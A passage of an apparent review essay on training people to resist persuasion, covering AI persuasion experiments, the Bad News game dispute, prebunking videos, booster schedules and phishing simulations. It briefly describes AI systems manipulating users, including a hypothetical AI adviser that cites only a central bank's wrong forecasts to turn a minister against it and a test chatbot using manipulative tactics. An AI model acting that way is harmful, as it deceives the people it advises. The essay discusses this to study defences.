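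As Naaman describes it, the debriefing told people that the assistant had been biased. That is closer to the weaker treatment of 2002, in which students heard that they were vulnerable, than to the encounter with the stockbroker. A participant who is sure that the assistant did not affect him can accept that it was biased and still see nothing to correct. Showing him his own answers from before and after he used the assistant might have worked better, but this has not been tested.

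### A demonstration with an AI persuader

Such a demonstration would be easy to build. As in the attitude-shift experiments, a person rates a statement before and after talking to an AI system instructed to argue one side. Afterwards, the person sees both ratings and the instructions.

Researchers already collect the ratings, but the change in one person's answer is a poor measure of persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) explains that its own before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of persuasion, because the model nearly always argued against the participant's starting position. Someone who gives an unusually extreme answer on Monday will tend to give a milder one on Tuesday even if nobody speaks to him in between. A trainer who presents such a change as proof that the AI fooled him is therefore misleading him.

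The remedy is to use several topics and toss a coin for the side the AI takes on each. The person's average movement towards the AI is then

pull = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ (afterᵢ − beforeᵢ)

where n is the number of topics and sᵢ is +1 if the AI argued for the statement and −1 if it argued against. Ordinary drift is as likely to count for the AI as against it, so it cancels out on average. Take a true pull of 9.4 points, the average in the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and assume that a person's changes scatter around their average by 15 points. With one topic, the pull is lost in the noise. With eight topics the standard error is 15/√8, or 5.3 points, and with sixteen it is 3.8, at which point 9.4 stands out fairly clearly. A busy minister might not sit through sixteen conversations. Showing him the average for a group would be quicker, but he could then decide that the others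 had produced it.

He may also reply that he changed his opinion because he learned something. *Just the Facts* (2026) shows how natural this answer is. It surveyed 584 people whose belief in conspiracy theories had fallen after an AI argued against those theories. Asked what had persuaded them, they overwhelmingly named facts, evidence and logic, and they were probably right. A 12-point change of opinion on trade policy might also be an improvement, whereas anyone persuaded by the fake stockbroker had clearly been fooled.

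If the minister moved towards whichever side the coin selected, his opinions after the conversations depended partly on a coin toss, and outside the exercise they would depend on whoever instructs the adviser. He might have weighed every argument sensibly and still be exposed, because he heard only one side. The trainer could also plant a few false claims and ask him afterwards which ones he had believed, which would be closer to the stockbroker example.

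Measuring opinions may miss changes in behaviour, however. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation, and found no correlation between how much each changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. A minister whose opinion ratings barely changed could still sign something he would otherwise have refused. The exercise should therefore include decisions, such as dividing a budget or approving a request, with the AI's side again chosen at random.

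No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how far a persuader shifted people's views, shown them the result, and then exposed them to another persuader. A proper test would include a control group that had the same conversations but never saw its results, and would bring both groups back weeks later. It would also have to follow participants whose views did not shift. Researchers would have to tell them so for the demonstration to be fair, and this may make them more confident even though they resisted only a few short conversations with a system they had no reason to trust.

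## The Bad News game and the dispute over what it teaches

Unlike the students tricked by the fake stockbroker, players of Bad News carry out the tricks themselves. More than a million people have played the free browser game, which the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden developed with DROG, a Dutch media platform. It trains people to recognise techniques instead of particular claims. This is meant to solve the problem that the official with three prepared answers couldn't overcome.

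### How the game works

The player starts as an anonymous user of a simulated Twitter and tries to build a fake news empire. Each post the player chooses can change two meters, one for followers and one for credibility. A player whose credibility falls to zero loses. To win, the player must earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people through fake accounts, using emotional language, turning groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents, and trolling, which means provoking outrage. The game takes about 15 minutes. Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 backed by the British Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations, works in almost the same way but covers only three techniques: fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

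The theory comes from McGuire, who predicted that people would gain more resistance from producing defensive material than from reading it. The game's invented posts are the weakened dose. Choosing between them is supposed to make players think about why a technique works, so that they recognise it later in new claims. The developers hoped for a "broad-spectrum vaccine" against misinformation.

Playing the villain may not be essential. Bad Vaxx, a later game about vaccine misinformation, has one version in which the player spreads it and another in which the player fights it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (2025) reports three randomised trials with 2,326 participants. Both versions helped people tell vaccine misinformation from other content, but the one in which the player fights misinformation worked better.

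### The first tests

Roozenbeek and van der Linden published the first large test of Bad News in 2019. About 14,000 players agreed to rate the reliability of five posts on a 1-to-7 scale before and after the game. Ratings of the three fake posts fell (d of at least 0.30 for each), while ratings of the two true posts hardly changed (d of 0.04 or less).

The study had no control group. People who see the same post twice in half an hour may rate it lower the second time because they have thought about it or guessed what the researchers hope to find. The players also chose to play and to answer the questions, so they may have been unusually interested in misinformation.

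Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, dealt with the first problem by randomly assigning 198 people to play either Bad News or Tetris. Participants rated 18 fake headlines before and after playing. The researchers invented the headlines, partly so that nobody could remember them from the news. One claimed that right-wing people lie more often than left-wing people. Average ratings fell by 0.45 points after Bad News and by 0.09 after Tetris, a difference of about a third of a point on a seven-point scale (d = 0.60). None of these headlines had appeared in the game, so this is what McGuire called refutational-different protection. He found it in two early experiments but not in the follow-up where the attack came immediately.

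The players also became more confident in their ratings (d = 0.52 compared with Tetris). Basol and colleagues found this reassuring because the gain was limited to the 71% who had changed their ratings "in the right direction". But the right direction meant rating fake headlines lower, which someone who had become more suspicious of everything would also have done.

Participants also rated three true headlines, but the paper does not analyze those ratings. Later studies of such games had similar gaps. In 2023, *How to "inoculate" against multimodal misinformation* tested Cat Park, a game about misleading images, but left the effect on people's judgments of real information to future work.

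### The reanalysis of 2023

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed the raw data from five papers, four on Bad News and one on Go Viral!. For each participant, they calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures discernment, and an index of how strictly the person judged the news, which measures response bias. They then pooled the changes in these scores from before the game to after it, and did the same for people who had played Tetris or no game.

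| Change from before to after (Cohen's d) | Discernment | Strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News or Go Viral! | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Tetris or no game | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The difference in strictness was statistically significant, but the difference in discernment was not. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games make people more likely to call any news false, including true news.

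The original researchers had reason to think otherwise, since belief in the fake items had fallen much more than belief in the true ones. But greater strictness can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose someone calls 93% of true headlines and 50% of fake ones reliable. If they become stricter but no better at telling the two apart, those figures might fall to 84% and 31%, a drop of 9 points for true headlines and 19 for fake ones.

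The choice of headlines also matters. In the 2019 study, discernment improved slightly (d = 0.17), but the two true posts said that Donald Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain was going to leave the European Union. Players rated these 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game, and becoming more suspicious was unlikely to make them doubt either. The fake posts were plausible inventions, such as a delay to the next season of *Game of Thrones* over a salary dispute. The study by Basol and colleagues used true headlines that were as obscure as the fake ones, including one about poor television ratings for the Super Bowl, and discernment did not improve.

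The developers had run one of the reanalysed experiments to check for this kind of problem, and its results differed between two sets of eight headlines. Players became stricter after Bad News with the first set (d = 0.39), but neither strictness nor discernment changed significantly with the second, whose true and fake headlines were easier to tell apart.

The evidence against a benefit, however, is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The pooled figures imply a standard error of about 0.15 for the difference in discernment, so the true value could plausibly lie between −0.2 and 0.4. Participants in several experiments rated only two or three true headlines, too few to measure any one person's discernment well. Five papers had failed to show an improvement, but they had not ruled out a small one.

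Strictness scores can also rise when judgment improves. Someone who learns to reject fake headlines and still accepts true ones will call fewer headlines reliable overall, which raises their score. The harmful change is a fall in belief in true news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found such falls in several experiments, but they were mostly smaller than the falls in belief in fake news.

### The Indian result

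A 2023 study by Iyengar and colleagues seemed to contradict the critics. It tested Bad News on 1,002 adults from Indian universities and found a clear improvement that remained after reanalysis (d = 0.45). But the first test used one set of headlines for everyone, and the second test used another. If the second set was easier, people would have appeared to improve without learning anything.

*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the two sets in reverse order. The area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Strictness did not change significantly either, which counts against the critics' earlier finding as well as the developers'.

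Easier headlines do not explain the original result, because the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order should then have improved, and they did not. The headlines were older by the time of the new study, and its participants came from an online panel instead of universities. The study also had no control group, and although it was large enough to detect an effect of d = 0.30, it could easily have missed one of 0.10.

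Other recent results are mixed but mostly small. Among 516 Swedish pupils, the area under the curve rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played Bad News. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting half, so pupils put about four more of every 100 such pairs in the right order. Seabrooke and colleagues dismiss the gain as negligible because the reported d is only 0.06. That figure looks too low, since the 2019 players improved slightly less, from 0.88 to 0.91, and their d was 0.17.

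### The reply from the developers' side

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, answered the criticism by using the critics' own method to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They concluded that both games and short videos improve discernment without making people more suspicious or credulous overall. Van der Linden, who helped develop Bad News, is a co-author.

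If both parts of this conclusion hold, inoculation also makes people more willing to believe reliable information, an effect its developers had rarely claimed. Discernment can improve without a change in response bias only if people both reject more of the unreliable items and accept more of the reliable ones. Accepting more reliable information would help an official who mostly gets good advice.

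Several differences between the analyses help explain why they disagree. Simchon and colleagues had many more experiments, and theirs included videos, which may teach something that the games do not. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also discounted the 2019 improvement because the true posts in that test were too obvious. Pooling more experiments makes the average more precise, but it cannot correct for true items that nobody would doubt, and experiments that use such items will make the training look better than it is.

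The statistical models also differ. The 2023 analysis scored each participant separately, which is unreliable when a score is based on two or three true headlines. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates individuals and experiments together and pulls the most erratic estimates towards the average. With data from 37,025 people, such a model can detect an improvement far too small to show up in the earlier analysis.

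The two results on discernment are therefore compatible if the improvement is small. The results on suspicion are harder to reconcile. The 2023 estimate was 0.41 and clearly above zero, while the later analysis found no increase. The videos might explain the difference if they add less suspicion than the games do. Otherwise, the headlines probably explain it, as they did when the same game changed strictness with one set of headlines but not with another.

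In the newsletter article *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Stafford says that the new analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. He still has doubts because all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake items with unrealistically clear signs of being fake, combining them does not remove it. Van der Linden's involvement in both the games and the analysis is another reason to want outside confirmation, though the group published its data and code. Among the critics, Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that people may learn more from judging many examples with feedback than from explicit rules, and they have been developing training of that kind.

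### What other researchers have found

Outside analyses have not yet settled the question. In a 2025 preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, Sun, Bai and colleagues combined individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants in a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter about what they accepted as true but did not improve their discernment. Paying people for correct answers improved discernment without making them stricter, which suggests that some errors come from a lack of effort.

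This supports the critics' view, but it is weak evidence about games. Only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis had received inoculation. Sun and colleagues also needed a yes-or-no answer for every headline, so they treated the middle answer on odd-numbered scales as missing and excluded participants with missing answers. Bad News studies typically use a seven-point scale, on which 4 is a natural answer to an obscure headline. This rule excluded 28% of participants across all the experiments, and those who remained may have been unusually decisive.

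Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. They combined 42 studies and found that inoculation improves discernment, but only 12 of the studies had reported discernment, and many did not involve games. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, the studies that also appear in the 2023 reanalysis mostly show a loss of belief in real news in this meta-analysis too.

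Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay have begun a larger comparison of misinformation interventions using signal detection theory. In June 2025 they presented early results from 13 experiments, none of which tested an inoculation game, and said it was not yet clear what works (Pfänder and Altay, 2025, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*). Their earlier work on how people judge news without any training is more informative. In 298 of 303 comparisons, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, usually by a wide margin. In 203 comparisons, they made somewhat more errors about true news than about false news. If that is typical, the public already leans towards disbelief, and training that adds suspicion makes the problem worse.

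The games probably improve discernment slightly, if at all. It is unclear whether they also make people distrust reliable news. Protection also fades, and the next section covers how quickly this happens for games and videos.

### Whether the headlines resemble real manipulation

Both sides of the dispute rely on ratings of headlines, mostly short ones that the researchers wrote to illustrate a particular technique. A player who has just earned a badge for conspiracy theories can easily connect it with a headline about a conspiracy, but real manipulation can be less obvious.

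The developers defended using invented headlines, arguing that they isolate the technique and that nobody has seen them before. They also tested the game on misinformation that had gone viral on social media. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, recruited 2,188 people through the game's website for two experiments and reported that Bad News made them more resistant to such posts.

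This addresses the complaint about artificial headlines, but not the one about discernment. When other researchers later separated discernment from bias in these data, they found that discernment improved by 0.02 in the first experiment, while strictness rose by 0.37. In the second, discernment improved by 0.13 with one set of headlines and 0.05 with the other. Neither experiment had a control group.

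A more basic objection is that the six techniques may not be good signs of falsehood. Seabrooke and colleagues cite research that found highly polarised coverage of COVID-19 in reputable newspapers. An accurate report of a massacre will contain emotional language, and some opponents deserve to be discredited. If a technique is about as common in true reports as in false ones, learning to spot it will make people more suspicious but no more accurate. Critics say the game had this effect.

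This is also a problem for the vaccine analogy. A vaccine works because the immune system learns to recognise something that belongs to the virus and not to the patient, and misinformation may have no such marker. The philosopher Dan Williams rejects the analogy altogether, arguing that misinformation is not a virus and that nobody can be vaccinated against it. Basol and colleagues treat the analogy as a guide that need not hold in every detail. They point out that medicine also has therapeutic vaccines for people who are already ill, so inoculation need not be limited to people who have never encountered a false claim. That reasonably answers the complaint that McGuire's theory applied only to unchallenged beliefs, but it does not identify a marker that sets misinformation apart.

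### From a headline to a long conversation

If the optimistic analysis is right and the game improves discernment, players should be somewhat better at judging a new claim that uses one of the six techniques, even on an unfamiliar topic. This could help an official who receives a message from someone impersonating a colleague, or who talks to a chatbot that keeps hinting at a conspiracy.

Much of the training would not apply to a private conversation with a known adviser, because trolling and setting groups against each other are tactics for influencing crowds. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a model that used few manipulative cues was about as persuasive on policy as one that used far more. An adaptive persuader can also stop using emotional language if the official objects to it.

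Rating single items also misses the danger of selective evidence. For example, an AI system advising a finance minister might try to make him distrust the central bank. Over two months, it could mention every forecast the bank got wrong, with the correct dates and figures, and none of the more numerous forecasts it got right. If a researcher asked him to rate each statement, the minister would correctly call them all reliable, but he would still end up with a false belief about the bank.

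The badge for discrediting opponents might help him if the adviser sneered at the bank's economists. But a calm list of genuine errors looks like good advice, and sometimes it is. To notice the problem, he would have to ask how many forecasts the bank had made in total and get the answer from someone other than the adviser. Bad News does not teach this, and a test of separate headlines could not show whether he had learned it.

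The task also prompts participants to think about reliability, because they have to rate it from 1 to 7. A minister reading his morning briefing has no such prompt and may be thinking about the budget instead. The AI Watchdog results suggest that even people who notice manipulation may not resist it.

The increase in confidence could then do harm. If a 15-minute game leaves an official surer of his judgment but no better at judging evidence, it has strengthened the illusion of invulnerability that the fake stockbroker was meant to dispel.

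## Short prebunking videos, decay and booster sessions

The game Bad News takes about 15 minutes and only reaches people who choose to play it, whereas a 90-second video can run as an advertisement to people who never asked for training. Researchers at Cambridge and Bristol made five such videos with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Researchers have since tested these or closely related videos in online experiments and on YouTube, Twitter and Instagram.

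### What the videos teach

Each video covers one of five techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence (arguments that contradict each other), false dichotomies, scapegoating, and ad hominem attacks, which target a person instead of what they said. A video first warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, then explains the technique and shows it in a harmless example. The incoherence example comes from the cartoon series *Family Guy*. The makers kept politics out so that viewers would not feel the video was attacking their side.

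Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, ran six experiments in which 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or one about freezer burn. Participants then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had two versions, one using the technique and one making a similar point without it, and chance decided which version a person saw. For five of the experiments, the benefit of the video in Cohen's d was:

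| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Recognition improved two to three times as much as judgment of trustworthiness. The emotional-language video increased people's confidence twice as much as it improved their judgment of trustworthiness, which was also a concern with Bad News. The sixth experiment tested that video again a year later and found somewhat larger effects, whichever question came first.

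These scores are differences between average ratings, the kind of measure that Higham and colleagues criticised. The pooled analysis by Simchon and colleagues used a better measure and also found that videos improve discernment.

### One question on YouTube

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as YouTube advertisements in the United States. Over 15 days the advertisements reached about 5.4 million users, and 967,347 people watched for at least 30 seconds, at a cost of about five cents each. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers one multiple-choice question. The question presented a headline, such as one claiming that we must either improve education or deal with street crime, and asked which technique it contained. A control group that had not seen the videos got the same questions. 22,632 people answered,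 and the median viewer answered 18.4 hours after the video.

The researchers put the gain at "about 5%". They also reported a Cohen's h, a measure for comparing two proportions, of 0.09. An h of that size means that at most four or five more out of every 100 viewers who answered got the question right. This was just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The effect was larger for the false-dichotomy video (0.13) than for the one on emotional language (0.05).

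Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Users could skip the advertisement, and more than four in five did not watch 30 seconds of it. The trained group therefore included only people willing to watch a lesson on manipulation, while the control group also included people who would have skipped it. In addition, every headline contained a manipulation technique, so someone who had just seen the emotional-language video could answer correctly by choosing "emotional language" for any headline. The test therefore could not distinguish better judgment from a habit of seeing manipulation.

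### Recognising a technique and judging a claim

People can spot emotional language in a headline without being able to tell whether its claim is true. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, measured both abilities in five studies with 7,286 people. They used headlines based on true and false news content and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. The emotional-language video helped people spot the manipulative wording, but it helped them tell true headlines from false ones only when combined with an accuracy prompt, which draws attention to whether a claim is true. That improvement came from greater belief in the true headlines.

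Suppose an AI adviser tells a minister that a dam is about to fail and thousands of people will drown. A minister who has seen the video will notice the frightening wording. If he discounts the warning for that reason, the training has made his decision worse, because dams do fail and an accurate warning about one will be frightening. Noticing the wording helps him only if it leads him to ask for the engineers' measurements. An accuracy prompt presumably works by getting people to make that kind of check.

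The five studies may have been a hard test for the video, because their design suggests that manipulative wording was equally common in true and false headlines. If so, spotting it could not have helped anyone tell them apart. Such wording may be a better clue outside the laboratory. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found more negative emotion in misinformation than in other content. But manipulative wording would still be a poor clue to the reliability of an adviser that writes every briefing in the same even tone.

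People also have to notice a technique without being asked about it. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed participants the emotional-language video partway through a simulated feed and recorded which posts they liked and shared and how long they looked at each. In four experiments with 3,832 participants, the video clearly reduced sharing of manipulative posts in just one (d = 0.16), where the feed contained only posts that Roozenbeek and colleagues had written to test this technique. The effect on sharing disappeared when Wang and colleagues added posts that used other manipulation techniques or filled the feed with real tweets.

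They connect this to the transfer problem, the difficulty people have in applying a lesson outside the setting where they learned it. Participants may have kept sharing the real emotional tweets because many such tweets are not manipulative, but that doesn't explain why the video also failed in the feed of invented posts, where the emotional ones were manipulative by design.

### Twitter and Instagram

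Tests on real platforms have not given a clear answer either. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports two campaigns on Twitter, now X, with a pool of 967,640 users who followed accounts that had posted misinformation. One group was meant to see a 30-second version of the emotional-language video, and the other a video about how children learn. The researchers found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the links in each group led to unreliable sites.

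This is weak evidence that the video doesn't work, because few of the intended viewers saw it. To protect privacy, Twitter aimed the advertisements at only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' list and filled the remaining places with similar users. About a quarter of the targeted users watched, so at most 7.5% of the people whose posts the researchers analysed had seen the video, and nobody could tell which ones. When the researchers compared different periods around the campaign, from one hour to several days, they got significant results in opposite directions. They warn that other field studies may have mistaken such noise for success.

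The Instagram trial by van der Linden and colleagues appears much more successful by comparison. They showed a new 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. Among users who answered a two-option question one to ten days later, 60% of those shown the video identified the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%. The gap was 21 percentage points the first time and 22 the second.

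That is more than four times the YouTube gain, from a shorter video, and it did not decay over five months. The researchers suggest that a message about a single technique is easy to remember. But only people who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those it reached, could join the trained group, and under 1% of them answered the question. The control group was not selected this way. If people who sit through an advertisement about manipulation were already better at spotting it, they would still be better five months later, whether or not they remembered the video. The lack of decay seems to fit this explanation better than a lasting lesson, though the trial cannot rule out either. Google funded the study, and the researchers acknowledge the self-selection.

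Google has shown similar videos to tens of millions of people in Germany. Wang and colleagues point out that this campaign was also evaluated by asking people directly about the technique.

### How fast protection fades

The best evidence on decay comes from *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), which reports five experiments with 11,759 people. In the text experiment, people read a message that stated the scientific consensus on climate change and prepared them for a misleading petition against it. In the other experiments, people played the game Bad News or watched the video on emotional language, mostly in a 30-second version.

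In the text and game experiments, each trained person took the final test only once. The group had learned from three earlier experiments on Bad News, published in 2021, that repeated tests can themselves keep the protection going. Those experiments had also found that the game's effect decays within two months. The 2025 results, as Cohen's d against a control group, were:

| Training | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster at 8–9 days |
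|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video, with a test straight after it | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The rows measure different things, so only the share of each effect that remains is comparable. After just over a week, the text had kept 52% of its effect and the game 31%. The game's score was based only on misleading posts, so part of what faded may have been general suspicion of posts rather than skill at spotting misleading ones.

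The video's effect seems to last longest, with 78% remaining after 29 days, but everyone in that experiment took a test immediately after watching. In the experiments where not everyone took an immediate test, the video's effect was no longer significant within two weeks. The Twitter paper by Roozenbeek and colleagues cites a study by Capewell and others in which the effect of the same video had decayed within 48 hours. Answering questions for a few minutes may have done more to preserve the lesson than the choice between text, game and video.

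Maertens and colleagues found that protection fell fastest at the start, with no sign of the rise that McGuire had predicted for the first days after training. This weakens the case for preparing an official several days before a difficult conversation, although McGuire's prediction was about new arguments and the text experiment used the argument people had prepared for.

Dropout at 30 days was high, at 48% for the text, 47% for the game and 60% for the video. The rates were similar in the trained and control groups, which makes a false difference between them less likely. But the people who stayed may be unusually conscientious, and perhaps better at remembering what they learned. Their average age was 53 in the last video experiment, compared with 46 in the two before it, which recruited through the same panel company. Other people may therefore retain less of the training than the published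 curves show.

### Memory and boosters

Maertens and colleagues compared McGuire's explanation, that threat motivates people to defend a belief, with a simpler one, that protection lasts as long as people remember the training. They gave participants a 12-question quiz on the training and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. Memory predicted resistance more strongly than motivation did in all three training formats.

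This correlation does not prove that memory causes resistance, because people who pay close attention will both remember more and judge better. For the text, a correlation was also nearly guaranteed, because participants read the scientific consensus in the training and then had to say what it was in the test.

The boosters provide a better test because participants were randomly assigned to them. Nine days after the first video, one group saw a video that repeated the explanation without any warning. Another saw a video with threatening music and warnings but no explanation. A third watched the original again. At 29 days, the effects were 0.44 for the explanation video, 0.26 for the threat video and 0.25 for the original video, compared with 0.23 for people with no booster. The threat video did not make people feel more motivated.

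This favours memory over threat, although one result does not fit neatly. Watching the original video again improved memory quiz scores at least as much as the explanation video did, yet it left people hardly better at spotting manipulation than those with no booster. Similarly, a five-minute booster game for Bad News improved memory but had no significant effect on resistance at 29 days, though that analysis included only about 330 people and could have missed a moderate effect. Remembering a lesson may be necessary for using it, but it does not seem to be enough.

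### How often someone would need a booster

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a person would need a booster to keep at least half of the first effect. If protection shrinks by the same proportion every day, the time it takes to halve is

half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(E₀ / Eₜ)

where E₀ is the effect immediately after training and Eₜ the effect t days later. For the text this gives 8 × 0.693 / ln(0.739 / 0.384), or about 8.5 days. For the game it gives about 5.4 days, and for the video with a test about 81 days, far beyond the last measurement.

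Forgetting slowed down for the text. Its measured effect after 29 days was 0.28, whereas a constant rate of forgetting would have left 0.07. A line between the measurements at 8 and 29 days puts the halfway point at day 11. A first booster is therefore due after 8 to 11 days for the text and after 5 to 7 for the game. The margins are wide because the uncertainty in the 8-day text result alone would allow anything from 4 to 20 days.

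Later boosters can probably be further apart. People who read the text again on about day 8 still had an effect of 0.48 three weeks later, or 64% of the original. If the second reading restored the full effect, which nobody measured, the new half-life was about 33 days. Readers would then need one booster after about a week and another each month, or about a dozen in the first year. There is no evidence that a booster slows forgetting among Bad News players. If it doesn't, a player would need about 68 five-minute sessions a year.

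This estimate assumes that the people who dropped out forgot at the same rate as those who stayed, and that a tenth booster works as well as the first. The second assumption is doubtful because people get bored. Even the advantage of one extra reading over none (0.48 against 0.28) was not statistically significant. Following each video with a short quiz and a booster within a week would be sensible, since the 81-day figure depends on a test that YouTube viewers do not take.

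The schedule would also preserve only what the training taught. The text teaches people to resist one misleading petition, and the video teaches them to recognise one technique. Given what Pennycook and colleagues found, an official who wants better judgment should probably also practise checking whether emotional claims are true, but nobody has measured how long the benefit of combining that practice with learning to recognise a technique lasts.

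Repetition also helps the persuader. A minister who gets a booster once a month may talk to his AI adviser on twenty working days in between, and the adviser can return to its argument each time. A reminder during the conversation would not depend on him remembering a lesson from a month ago. In *AI Watchdog*, people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics. Learning about the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce how often people followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with the control group. A simple warning when the software detected a tactic cut compliance from 71.7% to 53.7%. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the advance lesson.

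## Simulated phishing and staff under continuous attack

Many large employers already give their staff something close to a monthly booster. They send fake phishing emails that imitate a colleague, a bank or the IT department to get someone to click a link or enter a password. Anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the trick. Security specialists call this embedded training. Like the demonstration with the fake stockbroker, it teaches people right after they make a mistake.

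Phishing resembles the official's situation more closely than headlines and videos do. Real phishers keep trying for years, dropping the messages that fail and reusing the ones that work. Their targets are busy with other work, and nobody asks them to rate an email's reliability before they open it. The outcome is an action, which researchers can count without asking about opinions. But a phisher needs only a careless moment, whereas an adviser may change someone's mind gradually, through arguments they have thought about.

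### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing at a large American medical centre. The centre randomly divided the 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee about one fake email a month. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a lesson, either a static page or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them.

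Averaged over the ten emails, 13.76% of the control group and 12.04% of the trained groups clicked, so training prevented about one click in eight. The difference is 1.7 percentage points, although Ho and colleagues describe it as a "1.7% lower failure rate". After adjusting for the email, the month and people's earlier failures, they found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. Training made little difference to the vacation message, which drew clicks from 31.0% of the control group and about 30.8% of the trained groups. The trial sent its emails in a preset order, but a real attacker could see which message worked and send more like it.

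The 1.7-point average benefit probably understates the lesson's effect on people who saw it. Only those who clicked got a lesson, so in any month many members of the "trained" groups had not yet been trained. If a third of them had seen a lesson by a typical month, an average benefit of 1.7 points would mean about 5 points for that third. Officials would presumably receive training whether or not they had made a mistake, so the centre's compulsory annual security course may be a closer comparison. Employees who had recently taken it clicked as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. But everyone had taken the course, so this comparison would miss any lasting benefit.

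Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking a simulated phishing link than those who had received one but not finished it. Ho and colleagues doubt that this difference arose only because more careful people chose to finish, since completing a static lesson brought no such advantage. But people completed the general interactive lesson half as often as the general static one, so those who finished the interactive lesson may have been unusually careful.

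In the first month of the trial, 9.7% of employees clicked on a simulated phishing email, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

### When training seemed to make people worse

An earlier trial found no benefit from training. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, during which each received eight fake phishing emails. A random half were shown an optional training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half, and took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, against 2,155. These totals include first mistakes, which the page came too late to prevent, but more people also clicked on two or more emails with training (801) than without it (647).

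One possible reason is that the page reassured people. In a survey after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the answer "the company is protecting me from bad emails". Only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) suspected something similar in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, which analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university staff. People who clicked on one fake email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson in itself raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that employees learn that clicking is harmless, because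 all it does is bring up a friendly page.

The increase nearly vanished after lessons that explained the emotions and mental shortcuts behind the mistake and urged people to report suspicious emails. Such lessons may be better, but the type of email could also account for some of the improvement, because the university did not assign lessons at random and used the emotional explanation only with emails that played on curiosity. Everyone who clicked saw some kind of lesson, so researchers cannot use the records to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking without consequences.

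### Why other studies found benefits

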